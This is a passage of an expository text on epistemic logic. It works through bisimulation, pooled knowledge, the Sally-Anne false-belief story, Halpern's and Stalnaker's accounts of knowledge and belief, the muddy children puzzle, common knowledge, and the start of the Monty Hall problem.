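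Bisimilar worlds satisfy exactly the same formulas built from K. The proof is by induction on the formula. Bisimilar worlds agree on the basic propositions because their labels match. If they agree on two formulas, they also agree on the negation of each and on their conjunction. For knowledge, suppose that bisimilar worlds agree on φ and that K_a φ is true at w, and take any v′ in R_a(w′). By the third condition, v′ has a bisimilar counterpart v in R_a(w). Since φ is true at v, it is also true at v′. This holds for every v′ in R_a(w′), so K_a φ is true at w′. The second condition gives the same argument in the other direction.

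Every formula built from K can be translated into first-order logic, with K becoming "for all accessible worlds". Van Benthem proved that a first-order formula is equivalent to one of these translations exactly when it has the same truth value at any two bisimilar worlds.

### Merging the copies

In a finite model, the following procedure finds all the bisimilar worlds:

1. Put worlds with the same label into one group.
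2. Compare the worlds within each group. If, for some agent, the accessible worlds of one belong to different groups from those of another, put the two worlds into separate groups.
3. Repeat the second step until it changes nothing, then merge each group into a single world.

In the merged model, an agent has an arrow from one group to another if she had an arrow from some member of the first to some member of the second. Every round but the last creates at least one new group, so there are never more rounds than worlds.

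To get a model with duplicates, suppose agent 2 sends her message either by text or by email. She knows which she used, but agent 1 finds out only if the message arrives. The vocabulary still contains only p. Let s and u be the worlds where she sent a text, and s′ and u′ the corresponding worlds where she sent an email.

| World | Sunny? | Agent 1 cannot rule out | Agent 2 cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
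| s | yes | s, s′, t | s, u |
| s′ | yes | s, s′, t | s′, u′ |
| u | yes | u | s, u |
| u′ | yes | u′ | s′, u′ |
| t | no | s, s′, t | t |

Grouping by label gives {s, s′, u, u′} and {t}. Agent 1 has arrows from s and s′ into both groups, but from u and u′ only into the sunny one, so the sunny group splits into {s, s′} and {u, u′}. In the next round, s and s′ still match, because from each of them agent 1 has arrows into {s, s′} and {t}, and agent 2 has arrows into {s, s′} and {u, u′}. The worlds u and u′ also match, so the procedure stops. Merging each group into a single world gives back the original three-world model. This loses only the difference between a text and an email, which no formula built from p and K could express.

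Merging any more worlds would change what the agents know. Roelofsen and Wang (2005) show in *Contraction Semantics for Distributed Knowledge* that for any two worlds in a fully merged finite model, some formula is true at one and false at the other. In the weather model, ¬p is true only at t, K_1 p only at u, and p ∧ ¬K_1 p only at s.

### What merging does to pooled knowledge

Merging preserves what each agent knows, but it can change what agents know together. The coin box is an example if we leave out Charles and use only one proposition, p, which says that the coins match. Alice still knows which side of the penny is up, and Bob knows which side of the quarter is up. The two p-worlds are w1 (HH) and w2 (TT), and the other two worlds are v1 (HT) and v2 (TH). Alice cannot tell w1 from v1, or w2 from v2. Bob cannot tell w1 from v2, or w2 from v1.

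The procedure starts with the groups {w1, w2} and {v1, v2}. From every world, each agent has one arrow into each group, so neither group splits. The merged model has two worlds, w, where p is true, and v, where p is false, and neither agent can tell them apart.

At w1, pooling what Alice and Bob know gives {w1, v1} ∩ {w1, v2} = {w1}, so together they know that the coins match. At w in the merged model, pooling gives {w, v} ∩ {w, v} = {w, v}, so together they do not know it. Yet w1 and w are bisimilar, and each of them individually knows the same formulas at w1 as at w.

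Van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer discovered the problem in a model with six worlds. According to a footnote, Mark Ryan noticed that four are enough. Van der Hoek and colleagues saw the problem as a fault in the standard definition of pooled knowledge, which intersects the agents' accessible sets. They doubted that group knowledge is useful if the members cannot reach it by communicating.

Alice and Bob cannot reach it if they may only use formulas built from p and K. Suppose Alice knows φ at w1. Then φ is true at w1 and v1. Since w2 is bisimilar to w1, and v2 to v1, φ is true at all four worlds, so telling Bob this rules out no worlds for him. The same goes for anything Bob can tell Alice. Galimullin and Kuijer consider agents who take turns and can speak infinitely often, but that would not help here, because each turn would leave the model unchanged.

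Roelofsen and Wang propose merging worlds that look like copies before working out pooled knowledge. In finite models, this gives the same results as the stricter definition based on formulas that the members know. But Roelofsen (2005), in *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited*, dismisses this idea as "nothing but a technical trick" and argues that the right definition depends on how the agents communicate. The stricter definition is correct if they have only the modeller's language, but if they can convey every distinction they can make, the intersection is correct and worlds that look like copies should not be merged. This seems right for the coins, since Alice can say "heads" whether or not the modeller has a symbol for it. Because she and Bob can talk, a model in which they could never find out whether the coins match would describe them poorly.

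The disagreement comes from the two readings of the arrows. Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, traces the problem to accessible sets that leave out worlds compatible with everything the agent knows. Every formula Alice knows at HH is also true at TH, but TH is not in her accessible set. On Hintikka's reading, the missing arrow from HH to TH is a mistake if formulas built from p and K express all her knowledge. On the reading in terms of information, there should be no arrow, because she has heard that the penny shows heads.

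Using a stricter test for copies does not repair merging. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, and also Roelofsen, describe a version of bisimulation that also compares the intersection of the agents' accessible sets for every group of agents. This test correctly separates w1 from w, and worlds that pass it also agree on all formulas about pooled knowledge. But w1 and w2 pass it, as do v1 and v2, and merging these pairs gives the same two-world model as before. So merging two worlds can change what a group knows even when the worlds agree on every formula about what individuals and groups know.

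### Counting worlds, counting labels

At s in the weather model, agent 2 has no doubt about the weather, but she doesn't know whether agent 1 knows that it is sunny. She has two accessible worlds, or one bit of uncertainty. Counting labels instead of worlds would give zero bits and miss this uncertainty.

Counting worlds has the opposite fault, because it includes redundant copies. In the model with texts and emails, agent 1 has three accessible worlds at s and agent 2 has two, so agent 1 appears more uncertain. Once the copies are merged, each agent has two. It therefore makes sense to merge before counting an individual agent's worlds if only p and the agents' knowledge of it matter. Merging can be a mistake for groups, however. Alice and Bob each have two accessible worlds before and after merging, but the number left when they pool their knowledge rises from one to two.

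We can often use the arrows to tell apart two worlds with the same label, as with s and u, but this doesn't work for w1 and w2. If we swap w1 with w2 and v1 with v2, the labels and the pattern of arrows stay the same, so neither can single out w1. Yet w1 and w2 are different worlds, one with two heads and one with two tails, and both Alice and Bob can tell them apart. If the modeller adds "the penny shows heads" to the vocabulary, all four worlds get different labels and the procedure merges none of them.

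## A moved marble: when the actual world is ruled out

Someone with a false belief has ruled out the actual world, unlike Ann, Alice, Bob and Charles, who were only uncertain about coins. The standard example is a story that psychologists use to test children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child is asked where Sally believes the marble is.

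Sally believes the marble is in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it. Let p stand for "the marble is in the basket", and take two worlds, *basket*, where p is true, and *box*, where p is false. The arrows now represent belief, so an agent has "ruled out" any world that conflicts with her beliefs, whether or not they are true.

| World | Marble in the basket? | Sally cannot rule out | Anne cannot rule out |
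|---|---|---|---|
| *box* | no | *basket* | *box* |
| *basket* | yes | *basket* | *basket* |

The actual world is *box*. Four claims about belief are true there:

- B_S p: Sally believes that the marble is in the basket.
- B_A ¬p: Anne believes that it isn't.
- B_A B_S p: Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. The only world accessible to Anne is *box*, and B_S p is true there.
- B_S B_A p: Sally believes that Anne also believes it is in the basket. The only world accessible to Sally is *basket*, and B_A p is true there.

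Sally is therefore wrong about Anne as well as the marble, while Anne is right about Sally and the marble. Sally's relation has no arrow from *box* to itself, so it isn't reflexive, but it meets the conditions for KD45.

Sally cannot discover her mistake by examining her own beliefs. In KD45, B(Bφ → φ) is valid, which means that an agent always believes that if she believes φ, φ is true. To prove this, suppose wRv. Using this arrow as both premises of the Euclidean condition gives vRv, so every accessible world has an arrow to itself. If she believes φ at v, φ must therefore be true at v. Only a world she has ruled out, such as *box*, can lack an arrow to itself.

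### From the story to the model

In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted out the story with dolls for 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 other children. They asked each child where Sally would look for her marble. Sixteen of the autistic children gave the wrong answer, compared with two of the children with Down's syndrome and four of the others.

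A child who passes the test believes that the marble is not in the basket and that Sally believes it is. Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing* (2018), points out that this combination is impossible under either of two principles. Under the first, if a believes that b believes φ, then a believes φ too. Hintikka accepted the corresponding principle for knowledge, since whatever Sally knows is true, but rejected it for belief. A child who passed while following it would believe both that the marble is in the basket and that it isn't. Under the second principle, the converse, a child attributes all her own beliefs to everyone else, which is one interpretation of how autistic children fail. If she passed, she would have to believe that Sally believes both that the marble is in the basket and that it isn't.

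Bolander derives the two-world model from the story using dynamic epistemic logic, in which actions turn one pointed model into another. Each action has its own small model, made of events instead of worlds. The model for moving the marble unseen has two events, *move* and *nothing*, and *move* is the one that actually happens. Anne's arrow from *move* leads back to *move*, because she knows what she is doing. Sally's arrow from *move* leads to *nothing*, because she thinks nothing is happening.

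We build the new model by pairing each old world with each event that could happen in it. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if she had an arrow from w to v and has one from e to f. Before the move there is only one world, with the marble in the basket. Pairing it with *move* gives *box*, and pairing it with *nothing* gives *basket*. Sally's arrow runs from *box* to *basket*, as in the table.

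Bolander illustrates a flaw in this method with a shorter story in which Sally never leaves the room. The same action still gives her a false belief, even though she watches Anne move the marble, because the arrows between the events imply that she sees nothing. He fixes this by attaching conditions to the arrows. Sally's arrow from *move* leads back to *move* if she can see Anne, and to *nothing* if she can't, and the label of each world records who can see whom. Two events are then enough for any such action. Without the conditions, an action among n agents would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events to cover every combination of onlookers. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that uses this logic to reason about what others believe.

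### Certain and wrong

Sally and Anne each have one accessible world, so by Hartley's measure each has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of uncertainty, although Anne is right and Sally is wrong. The number of accessible worlds measures how uncertain an agent is, but it indicates how much she has found out only if the actual world is among them.

An increase in uncertainty can be an improvement. In the story, we assume that Sally doesn't think about what Anne might want. Suppose that on her way back she remembers that Anne has always liked the marble, and begins to wonder whether Anne has moved it. Her accessible set grows from {*basket*} to {*box*, *basket*}. She now has one bit of uncertainty and no false belief about the marble.

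Removing worlds cannot correct Sally's mistake. Suppose Anne says, "The marble is in the box", and we treat this like the announcement about the coins, by removing every world where it is false. This removes *basket* and leaves Sally with no accessible worlds, so she believes everything, including contradictions. Bolander leaves announcements out of his formalisation partly for this reason. To change her mind sensibly, Sally has to readmit a world she had ruled out.

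### What the mark on the actual world adds

Now suppose Anne never touched the marble. The worlds, labels and arrows stay as they are. We only move the mark from *box* to *basket*, and the model describes a true belief instead of a false one.

Sally's accessible set is {*basket*} at both worlds, so for any φ, B_S φ has the same truth value at both. You therefore couldn't tell which world is actual from a complete list of her beliefs, including those about Anne and herself. To tell whether she is right, you also need the mark that shows which world is actual.

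The mark represents the storyteller's point of view, not Sally's or Anne's, although Anne agrees with it. If Anne forgot that she had moved the marble, her arrow from *box* would change but the mark would stay where it is. A child taking the test is in the storyteller's position, and marks *box* because she saw the marble go there. If she hadn't noticed the move, she would mark *basket* and still give the right answer about Sally by reporting her own false belief. Bolander notes that testers often also ask where the marble really is, which reveals whether the child missed the move.

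A single world, *basket*, is enough to represent Sally's point of view. If *basket* is actual, we can delete *box* without changing the truth value of any formula at *basket*, because no arrow leads from *basket* to *box*. Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, makes the same observation about worlds invisible from the actual one. But if *box* is actual, we need both worlds, *box* for how things are and *basket* for how Sally takes them to be.

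In a model of knowledge, the mark has less effect on whether the agent is right. If we moved it from heads to tails in Ann's original coin model, the coin would show tails, but everything Ann knew would still be true, because she could not rule out either world.

### What does Sally know?

To describe Sally's knowledge as well as her beliefs, we need a second accessibility relation. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) uses S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, and connects the two with three principles. An agent believes whatever she knows. If she believes something, she knows that she believes it, and if she doesn't believe it, she knows that she doesn't.

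They prove that under these principles the belief arrows determine the knowledge relation. Two worlds belong to the same group exactly when a chain of the agent's belief arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Sally has a belief arrow from *box* to *basket*, so the two worlds form one group, and K_S p is false at both. Even if the marble is still in the basket, she doesn't know that it is. This strict standard comes from reading the arrows in terms of information, since Sally has the same memories whether or not Anne has moved the marble.

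Since K_S p is false at *basket*, which is Sally's only accessible world for belief, B_S ¬K_S p is true. Sally is certain that the marble is in the basket and equally certain that she doesn't know it is. This is odd, because someone who is certain of something would normally say that she knows it. The principle Bφ → BKφ formalizes the idea that if an agent believes something, she believes that she knows it.

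### How belief collapses into knowledge

False belief is impossible if knowledge obeys S5, belief obeys KD45, knowing implies believing, and believing implies believing that one knows. Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), credits the argument for this to a 1978 work by Wolfgang Lenzen.

Suppose Sally believes p but does not know p.

1. She believes that she knows p, because believing implies believing that one knows.
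2. She knows that she doesn't know p, by negative introspection.
3. She therefore believes that she doesn't know p, because knowing implies believing.
4. Her beliefs in steps 1 and 3 contradict each other, which axiom D for belief does not allow.

So Sally cannot believe p without knowing it, and the same reasoning applies to any other belief. Since whatever she knows is true, all her beliefs are true, so the story of the marble cannot happen. The only part of KD45 the argument needs is that beliefs are consistent.

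Giving up consistency would be a poor solution, because an agent with contradictory beliefs believes everything. Logicians have instead tried giving up each of the other three principles. Their choices lead to different descriptions of Sally:

| Principle given up | If the marble is still in the basket, does she know it is? | If Anne has moved it, does she believe she knows where it is? | If Anne has moved it, does she know that she doesn't know? |
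|---|---|---|---|
| Believing implies believing that one knows | no | no | yes |
| Knowing implies believing, when the claim is itself about knowledge | no | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection for knowledge | yes | yes | no |

The top row is the model with the odd combination of certainties. Halpern is most sympathetic to this approach because such models are easy to build. He also mentions that the combination is less odd if believing something means knowing that it follows from an assumption one is making. If Sally merely assumes that nobody has touched the marble, she can sensibly admit that she doesn't know where it is.

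In his paper, however, Halpern mainly defends the option in the middle row. Step 3 applies "knowing implies believing" to the claim that Sally doesn't know p. According to Halpern, the usual arguments for that principle concern plain facts such as p, and it is far from clear what would justify a belief about one's own ignorance. He therefore keeps the principle only for formulas that contain neither K nor B, and changes the truth clause for B so that we ignore the worlds the agent has ruled out when we evaluate any belief, even one about knowledge.

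His example of a false belief has two worlds and the same structure as Sally's. In the full model, Sally cannot know p, because p is false at *box*, and she knows that she doesn't know it. Her beliefs include only *basket* as a possibility, so she believes that she knows p. She therefore knows something that she believes to be false. This makes sense if "she knows it" only means "it follows from her information", but people ordinarily mean something very different by "know".

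### Stalnaker's reply

Stalnaker keeps both links between knowledge and belief and gives up negative introspection. He uses a strong sense of belief, subjective certainty, in which believing something implies believing that one knows it. An agent who is certain of something false does not know it, since knowledge implies truth. But Stalnaker points out that if she knew that she didn't know it, her beliefs would be inconsistent. So step 2 fails for agents who are certain of something false, and those are the agents the argument is about.

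In this version, Sally's accessible sets for knowledge are {*box*, *basket*} at *box* and {*basket*} at *basket*. They have the same form as Bob's when he misread the penny. If the marble is still in the basket, Sally knows that it is. If Anne has moved it, Sally doesn't know where it is and, like Bob, doesn't know that she doesn't know.

We don't need to specify Sally's belief arrows separately, because in Stalnaker's system Bφ is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ. An agent believes something exactly when, for all she knows, she knows it. The textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* derives this in both directions. If Sally believes φ, she believes that she knows φ. Since her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't believe that she doesn't know φ, and since knowing implies believing, she doesn't know that she doesn't know φ. Conversely, if she doesn't believe φ, she knows that she doesn't believe it. She can infer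 from this that she doesn't know φ, so she knows that she doesn't know it.

For the marble, this definition gives the same belief arrows as the original table. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* shows that Stalnaker's axioms for knowledge and belief together imply that belief obeys KD45. Knowledge obeys S4.2, which is S4 plus ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬φ. This extra principle is the consistency of belief rewritten in terms of knowledge.

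With only two worlds, Sally knows p whenever she truly believes it, but this doesn't hold in general. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a counterexample with three worlds, which we can adapt to the marble. In the third world, *returned*, Anne moves the marble to the box, then changes her mind and puts it back before Sally returns. All three worlds are accessible to Sally for knowledge from *returned*, and the sets accessible from the other two worlds stay the same. At *returned*, she cannot rule out *basket*, where she knows p, so she believes p, and p is true. But she cannot rule out *box* either, so she doesn't know p. This is reasonable if her belief is true only because Anne changed her mind.

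The principle that believing something implies believing that one knows it is probably the most controversial part of the system. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* stresses that it does not fit the everyday concept of belief. Someone can believe that she left her keys at work without believing that she knows it. The collapse stops at step 1 for such beliefs, so they give no reason to abandon negative introspection. Stalnaker's reply matters for people who, like Sally, have no doubt.

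*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) raises a different objection, that Stalnaker's principles seem plausible only because "knowledge" shifts between two meanings. It can mean what an agent knows from the evidence she already has, or what she could come to know from evidence available to her. Sally already has her memory of putting the marble in the basket, and she could get more evidence by looking inside. The paper proposes separate operators for knowledge and knowability, and defines belief in terms of both.

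## Three muddy children: uncertainty about what others know

Amy and Ben have mud on their foreheads, and Lucy does not. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." All three already knew this, because each can see mud on somebody. He then asks, "Do you know whether you are muddy?" The children, who are truthful and reason perfectly, answer at the same time, and all three say no. When he asks again, Amy and Ben say yes.

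Amy reasoned that if she were clean, Ben would have seen no mud on anyone. After hearing the father, he would have known he was the muddy one and said yes the first time. He said no, so she must be muddy. Ben reasoned the same way about Amy. Neither could have found out without the father's remark, although it seemed to tell them nothing new.

*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) traces the idea back to at least 1823, when a footnote in an edition of Rabelais described a party game. Two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork and pinch their neighbours' faces, and each victim thinks the others are laughing at the other victim. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) takes a version with children from the logician Jon Barwise and uses it to introduce a study of what computers in a network can know about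 one another.

### The cube

A world has to settle which of the children are muddy, so there are 2³ = 8 worlds. We can write each as three digits, for Amy, Ben and Lucy in that order, where 1 means muddy and 0 means clean. The actual world is 110. A child cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in that child's own digit, so the accessible sets at 110 are:

- Amy: {110, 010}
- Ben: {110, 100}
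- Lucy: {110, 111}

Lines join each world to three others, one line for each child, so the drawing is a cube with a world at every corner. With n children there are 2ⁿ worlds, and *A Model for Knowledge* places them at the corners of an n-dimensional cube.

Let m stand for "at least one child is muddy", which is false only at 000. At 110, 000 is in no child's accessible set, but the model still needs it to represent what Amy knows about Ben's knowledge. Before the father speaks, Amy cannot rule out 010, where Ben would see two clean foreheads and be unable to rule out 000. So Amy and Ben both know m, but Amy does not know that Ben knows m. Without 000, Ben's accessible set at 010 would shrink to {010}, and K_A K_B m would wrongly be true at 110.

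*A Model for Knowledge* makes the same point with two players who each hold one of three cards, A, B and C. When the first player holds A and the second holds B, both can rule out the deal in which the first holds B and the second holds C. But as far as the first player knows, the second might hold C, and would then think that the first might hold B. The model therefore has to include this deal, even though both players know it is not the real one.

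### Common knowledge as reachability

In the marble story, we could delete *box* when *basket* was actual, because no arrow led from *basket* to *box*. In the cube, we can get from 110 to 000 by following one of Amy's arrows and then one of Ben's. A world v is *reachable* from w if a chain of arrows leads from w to v, where each arrow may belong to any member of the group.

Let Eφ mean that everyone in the group knows φ, let E²φ mean that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. Eφ is true at w when φ is true at every world one arrow away. Each further E adds one more arrow, so Eᵏφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world reachable from w by following k arrows.

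Common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, means that Eᵏφ is true for every k. So Cφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world reachable from w. The definition has infinitely many conditions, but in a finite model we can check it by following arrows from w until we reach no new worlds.

At 110, Em is true and E²m is false, because 000 is two steps away. Everyone knows that somebody is muddy, but not everyone knows that everyone knows it. If all three children were muddy, 000 would be three steps away, so E²m would be true and E³m false. In general, when k children are muddy, Eᵏ⁻¹m is true and Eᵏm is false.

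We can get from any corner of the cube to any other, so before the father speaks, no child is commonly known to be muddy or to be clean. But it is common knowledge that Amy knows whether Ben is muddy, because she knows this at all eight worlds.

### From eight worlds to one

A *public announcement* is a true statement that everyone hears, with common knowledge that everyone hears it. As with the two coins, we model it by removing every world where the statement is false and keeping the labels of the remaining worlds and the arrows between them. Van Ditmarsch credits a paper by Plaza with starting this approach. *A Model for Knowledge* adds that, strictly, 000 stays in the model and only the lines to it disappear. The result is the same, because nobody can then reach 000 from the other worlds.

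The children's answers are public announcements too. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) uses a version in which children who know step forward, and it treats no one stepping forward as a statement that none of them knows. The table shows what happens at the actual world, 110.

| Stage | Worlds left | Amy cannot rule out | Ben cannot rule out | Lucy cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
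| Before the father speaks | 8 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After "At least one of you is muddy" | 7 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After all three say no | 4 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After Amy and Ben say yes and Lucy says no | 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The father's statement removes 000. A child who was the only muddy one would now know it. At 010, for example, Ben's accessible set is {010}, so he would say yes. So when all three children say no, their answers remove 100, 010 and 001, the worlds with exactly one muddy child. Amy's only alternative to the actual world was 010, and Ben's was 100, so both now know that they are muddy.

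Lucy still can't tell 110 from 111. But at 111, every child would still have two accessible worlds and would say no again. When Amy and Ben say yes, their answers rule out 111, 101 and 011, so Lucy learns that she is clean.

The children's three "no" answers were true when they gave them, but Amy and Ben learned from them what they had just said they didn't know. Bob's sentence about the quarter in the coin box was of the same kind.

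If all three children were muddy, the model would still shrink from 8 worlds to 7, then 4, then 1, but the last step would come from a second round of "no" answers. All three would then say yes to the third question. In general, when k children are muddy, the muddy children first say yes to the kth question.

### The same two worlds before and after

At 110, each child has the same two accessible worlds after the father's statement as before, and so still has one bit of uncertainty. But at 010, the statement reduces Ben's accessible worlds from two to one. Since Amy cannot rule out 010, she now knows that Ben knows m, which she didn't know before. Because m is true at all seven remaining worlds, it has become common knowledge.

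The size of an agent's accessible set may therefore not reflect her uncertainty about what others know. In the weather model, agent 2's uncertainty about agent 1 gave her a second accessible world. Amy's uncertainty about Ben adds no worlds to her set, because the world where Ben sees no mud is the world where she is clean, which is already in the set. To find out what she doesn't know about Ben, we have to look at *his* accessible set in each world she cannot rule out.

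### If the father says nothing, or says more

Suppose the father asks his question without making his remark first. At every world in the full cube, each child has two accessible worlds, one in which they are muddy and one in which they are clean. All three would therefore answer no whichever world was actual, so their answers eliminate no worlds. The cube stays complete however many times he repeats the question.

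Halpern and Moses prove this by comparing a muddy child with a clean one. When two children are muddy, each of them sees one muddy forehead. A clean child sees the same when only one child is muddy. The clean child can never work out that she is muddy, because that would be false. The muddy child sees the same thing and hears the same answers, so she can't work out that she is muddy either.

Halpern and Moses add that it would not help if the father told each child m without the others noticing. Amy would still not know that Ben knows m. Van Ditmarsch describes a variant in which the father promises that each child will eventually get an envelope containing true information about the mud. Even if all the envelopes arrive before the father's first question, Amy and Ben never find out that they are muddy. When Ben says no, Amy can't tell whether he sees mud on her or is still waiting for his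 envelope.

A more informative statement can be less useful. *A Model for Knowledge* covers the case where the father says, "Amy is muddy." This removes four worlds instead of one, leaving 100, 101, 110 and 111. In each of them, Amy would say yes and Ben and Lucy would say no, so the answers remove no more worlds and Ben never learns whether he is muddy. Amy's answer no longer reveals whether she sees mud on anyone else, as her first answer did after the vaguer statement.

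In another of van Ditmarsch's variants, the same thing happens when the father makes his usual announcement and then empties a bucket of water over Amy. Everyone knows she is now clean, so Ben learns nothing about his own forehead when she says yes.

### What the arrows assume

The labels record only who is muddy. Everything else in the story is built into the arrows, or into our choice of which worlds to remove:

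- Everyone can see. Amy has no arrow between worlds that differ over Ben's or Lucy's forehead.
- Everyone hears the father. We removed 000 for all three children at once.
- The father and the children tell the truth. Otherwise we could not remove the worlds where their statements are false.
- Everyone reasons perfectly. We removed 010 after Ben said no because in that world he would have worked out that he was muddy.

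*A Model for Knowledge* calls these assumptions common knowledge in an informal sense, because they hold at every world even though the language has no formula for them. A modeller could add a proposition q, "no child is blind", which would be true at all eight worlds. Cq would then also be true, but no arrow would change. *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) points out that the standard solution also assumes the children have common knowledge of the cube itself.

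If an assumption is false, the removals can go wrong. Suppose that only Amy is muddy, but she mistakenly answers no to the first question. After the three noes, Ben and Lucy, like Sally, rule out the actual world, here 100. Ben is left with 110 and Lucy with 101, so, as van Ditmarsch notes, each wrongly concludes that they are muddy.

When the children are unsure whether an assumption holds, the modeller has to include it in the worlds' labels. In an exercise in *A Model for Knowledge*, one child may not have been listening, and the father may have said only that the field was muddy. Each label then needs two more entries, which can record what the father said and whether that child heard him.

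### A blind child

If Amy is blind and this is common knowledge, the eight worlds and their labels stay the same, and so do Ben's and Lucy's arrows. But Amy has arrows from every world to all eight, because she cannot see anyone's forehead. At 110 she has eight accessible worlds, while Ben and Lucy still have two each.

The father's statement removes 000 as before. Ben would now say yes at 010 and Lucy at 001, but Amy would not say yes in any world, even 100. So when all three say no, only 010 and 001 are removed, leaving five worlds. At 110, Ben still considers 100 possible, so he says no to the second question too. The second round of noes removes 011, where Ben and Lucy would both have said yes.

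The four worlds left are 100, 101, 110 and 111. Amy is muddy in all of them, so she says yes to the third question. If she had been clean, Ben or Lucy would have said yes, so she can infer from their answers that she is muddy. But the same four worlds remain when the father says "Amy is muddy", so Ben and Lucy never find out about themselves. Ben could learn whether he is muddy only if Amy's answer depended on what *she* saw, and she would say yes in all four worlds.

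### Does anyone ever have common knowledge?

Halpern and Moses argue that, strictly speaking, the father's statement never becomes common knowledge among real children. Whenever something is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is. So if the statement became common knowledge, all the children would have to start knowing that it was common knowledge at exactly the same moment. But real children take slightly different amounts of time to hear and understand a sentence, and none of them can be sure how long the others took.

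A simplified version of one of their examples shows why even a tiny uncertainty matters. Amy sends Ben a message that doesn't include the time, and both know it will arrive either immediately or one second later. Suppose she sends it at second 0 and it arrives immediately. She can't rule out that it arrived at second 1. If it had, Ben couldn't rule out that she sent it at second 1. If she had sent it then, she couldn't rule out that it arrived at second 2, and so on.

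However long they wait, this chain leads to a world where she has not sent the message yet. Every second adds another level of "Amy knows that Ben knows", but they never reach all of them. A shorter delay only adds levels faster. If Amy writes the time on the message and they share a clock, the chain breaks, and after one second it is common knowledge that she has sent it.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) suggests one reply, which is to model time in coarser units so that small differences in when the children understand the father no longer appear. Halpern and Moses think this is safe for the puzzle as long as the children never discover that they understood him at different times. Both papers also consider states weaker than common knowledge. In one, everyone comes to know something within a short interval, which is enough for actions that only have to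 happen at roughly the same time.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, change the definition instead. They consider what each person knows at the moment that person understands the statement, and these moments can differ. Amy, at her moment, knows that Ben, at his, knows that Amy, at hers, knows m, and so on without end. Under this definition, a note becomes common knowledge even if a reliable pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver it. In a model without time, such as the cube, the definition agrees with the usual one.

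These replies don't help with an objection that doesn't involve time. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people never have common knowledge, or even an approximation of it. In his dissertation, also called *Uncommon Knowledge*, he imagines a game show in which two contestants can see each other's faces and a sapling five feet ten inches tall. They win a million dollars if both press a button and the sapling is taller than six inches.

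Each contestant can judge the height to within six inches and the other's best guess to within one inch. If my best guess is 70 inches, yours may be 69 for all I know. If it is, you can't rule out that mine is 68, and so on down. About sixty arrows lead to a world where the sapling is no more than six inches tall. So it is not common knowledge that the sapling is taller than six inches, although both contestants would obviously press the button.

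Lederman concludes that common knowledge doesn't explain how people coordinate, but Halpern and Moses think some tasks require it. They consider two generals who will attack only if they are certain to attack together. The generals can communicate only by messengers, who may get lost. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals would need common knowledge that they are attacking, and that no number of messages can provide it. Lederman finds it absurd that generals who had exchanged seventeen messages would stay in their camps. The proof is correct for generals who insist on certainty, but real generals would probably accept a small risk.

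The muddy children need far fewer levels of mutual knowledge than the generals. Fagin and colleagues point out that when k children are muddy, Eᵏm is enough to solve the puzzle, and Lederman agrees that the children need only finitely many levels. Amy and Ben need two levels, one more than they had before their father spoke.

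## Three doors and a prize: likelihood and how the evidence arose

On a game show, a prize is equally likely to be behind each of three doors. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3, shows you that nothing is behind it, and asks whether you want to switch to door 2. You know that the rules require him to open one of the two doors you didn't pick, without revealing the prize.

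This is the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of a real show. Steve Selvin posed it in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant answered it in her magazine column in 1990. According to Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* (2003), that column reportedly drew a larger response than any other she wrote.

You lose by switching only if the prize is behind door 1, your first choice, and the chance of that is one in three. A model whose worlds record only where the prize is doesn't show this. It has three worlds, 1, 2 and 3, and you can't rule out any of them until the host opens door 3, which removes world 3. Worlds 1 and 2 remain, and nothing in the model makes either more likely, so it gives you no reason to switch.

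### Recording which door the host opens

To see what went wrong, we can add the door the host opens to each world's label. The rules allow four worlds. In (1,3), for example, the prize is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3. He has a choice only when the prize is behind door 1. The table gives each world's probability, before he opens a door, for three ways he might choose.

| World | No preference | Opens door 3 whenever he can | Opens door 2 whenever he can |
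|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1,3) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (2,3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (3,2) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Halpern's *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (2006) gives the weights in the first column for an older puzzle with the same structure. In that puzzle, a jailer tells one of three prisoners which of the other two will be executed.

Suppose the host has no preference. When he opens door 3, only (1,3) and (2,3) remain, with weights 1/6 and 1/3. Dividing both by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, gives a probability of 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2.

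If you know that he opens door 3 whenever he can, the same two worlds remain, but each now has weight 1/3, so the odds are even and you gain nothing by switching. If he opens door 2 whenever he can, the fact that he opened door 3 tells you that the prize is behind door 2. More generally, let q be the probability that he opens door 3 when the prize is behind door 1. Once he has opened door 3, the probability that the prize is behind door 1 is

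(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q),

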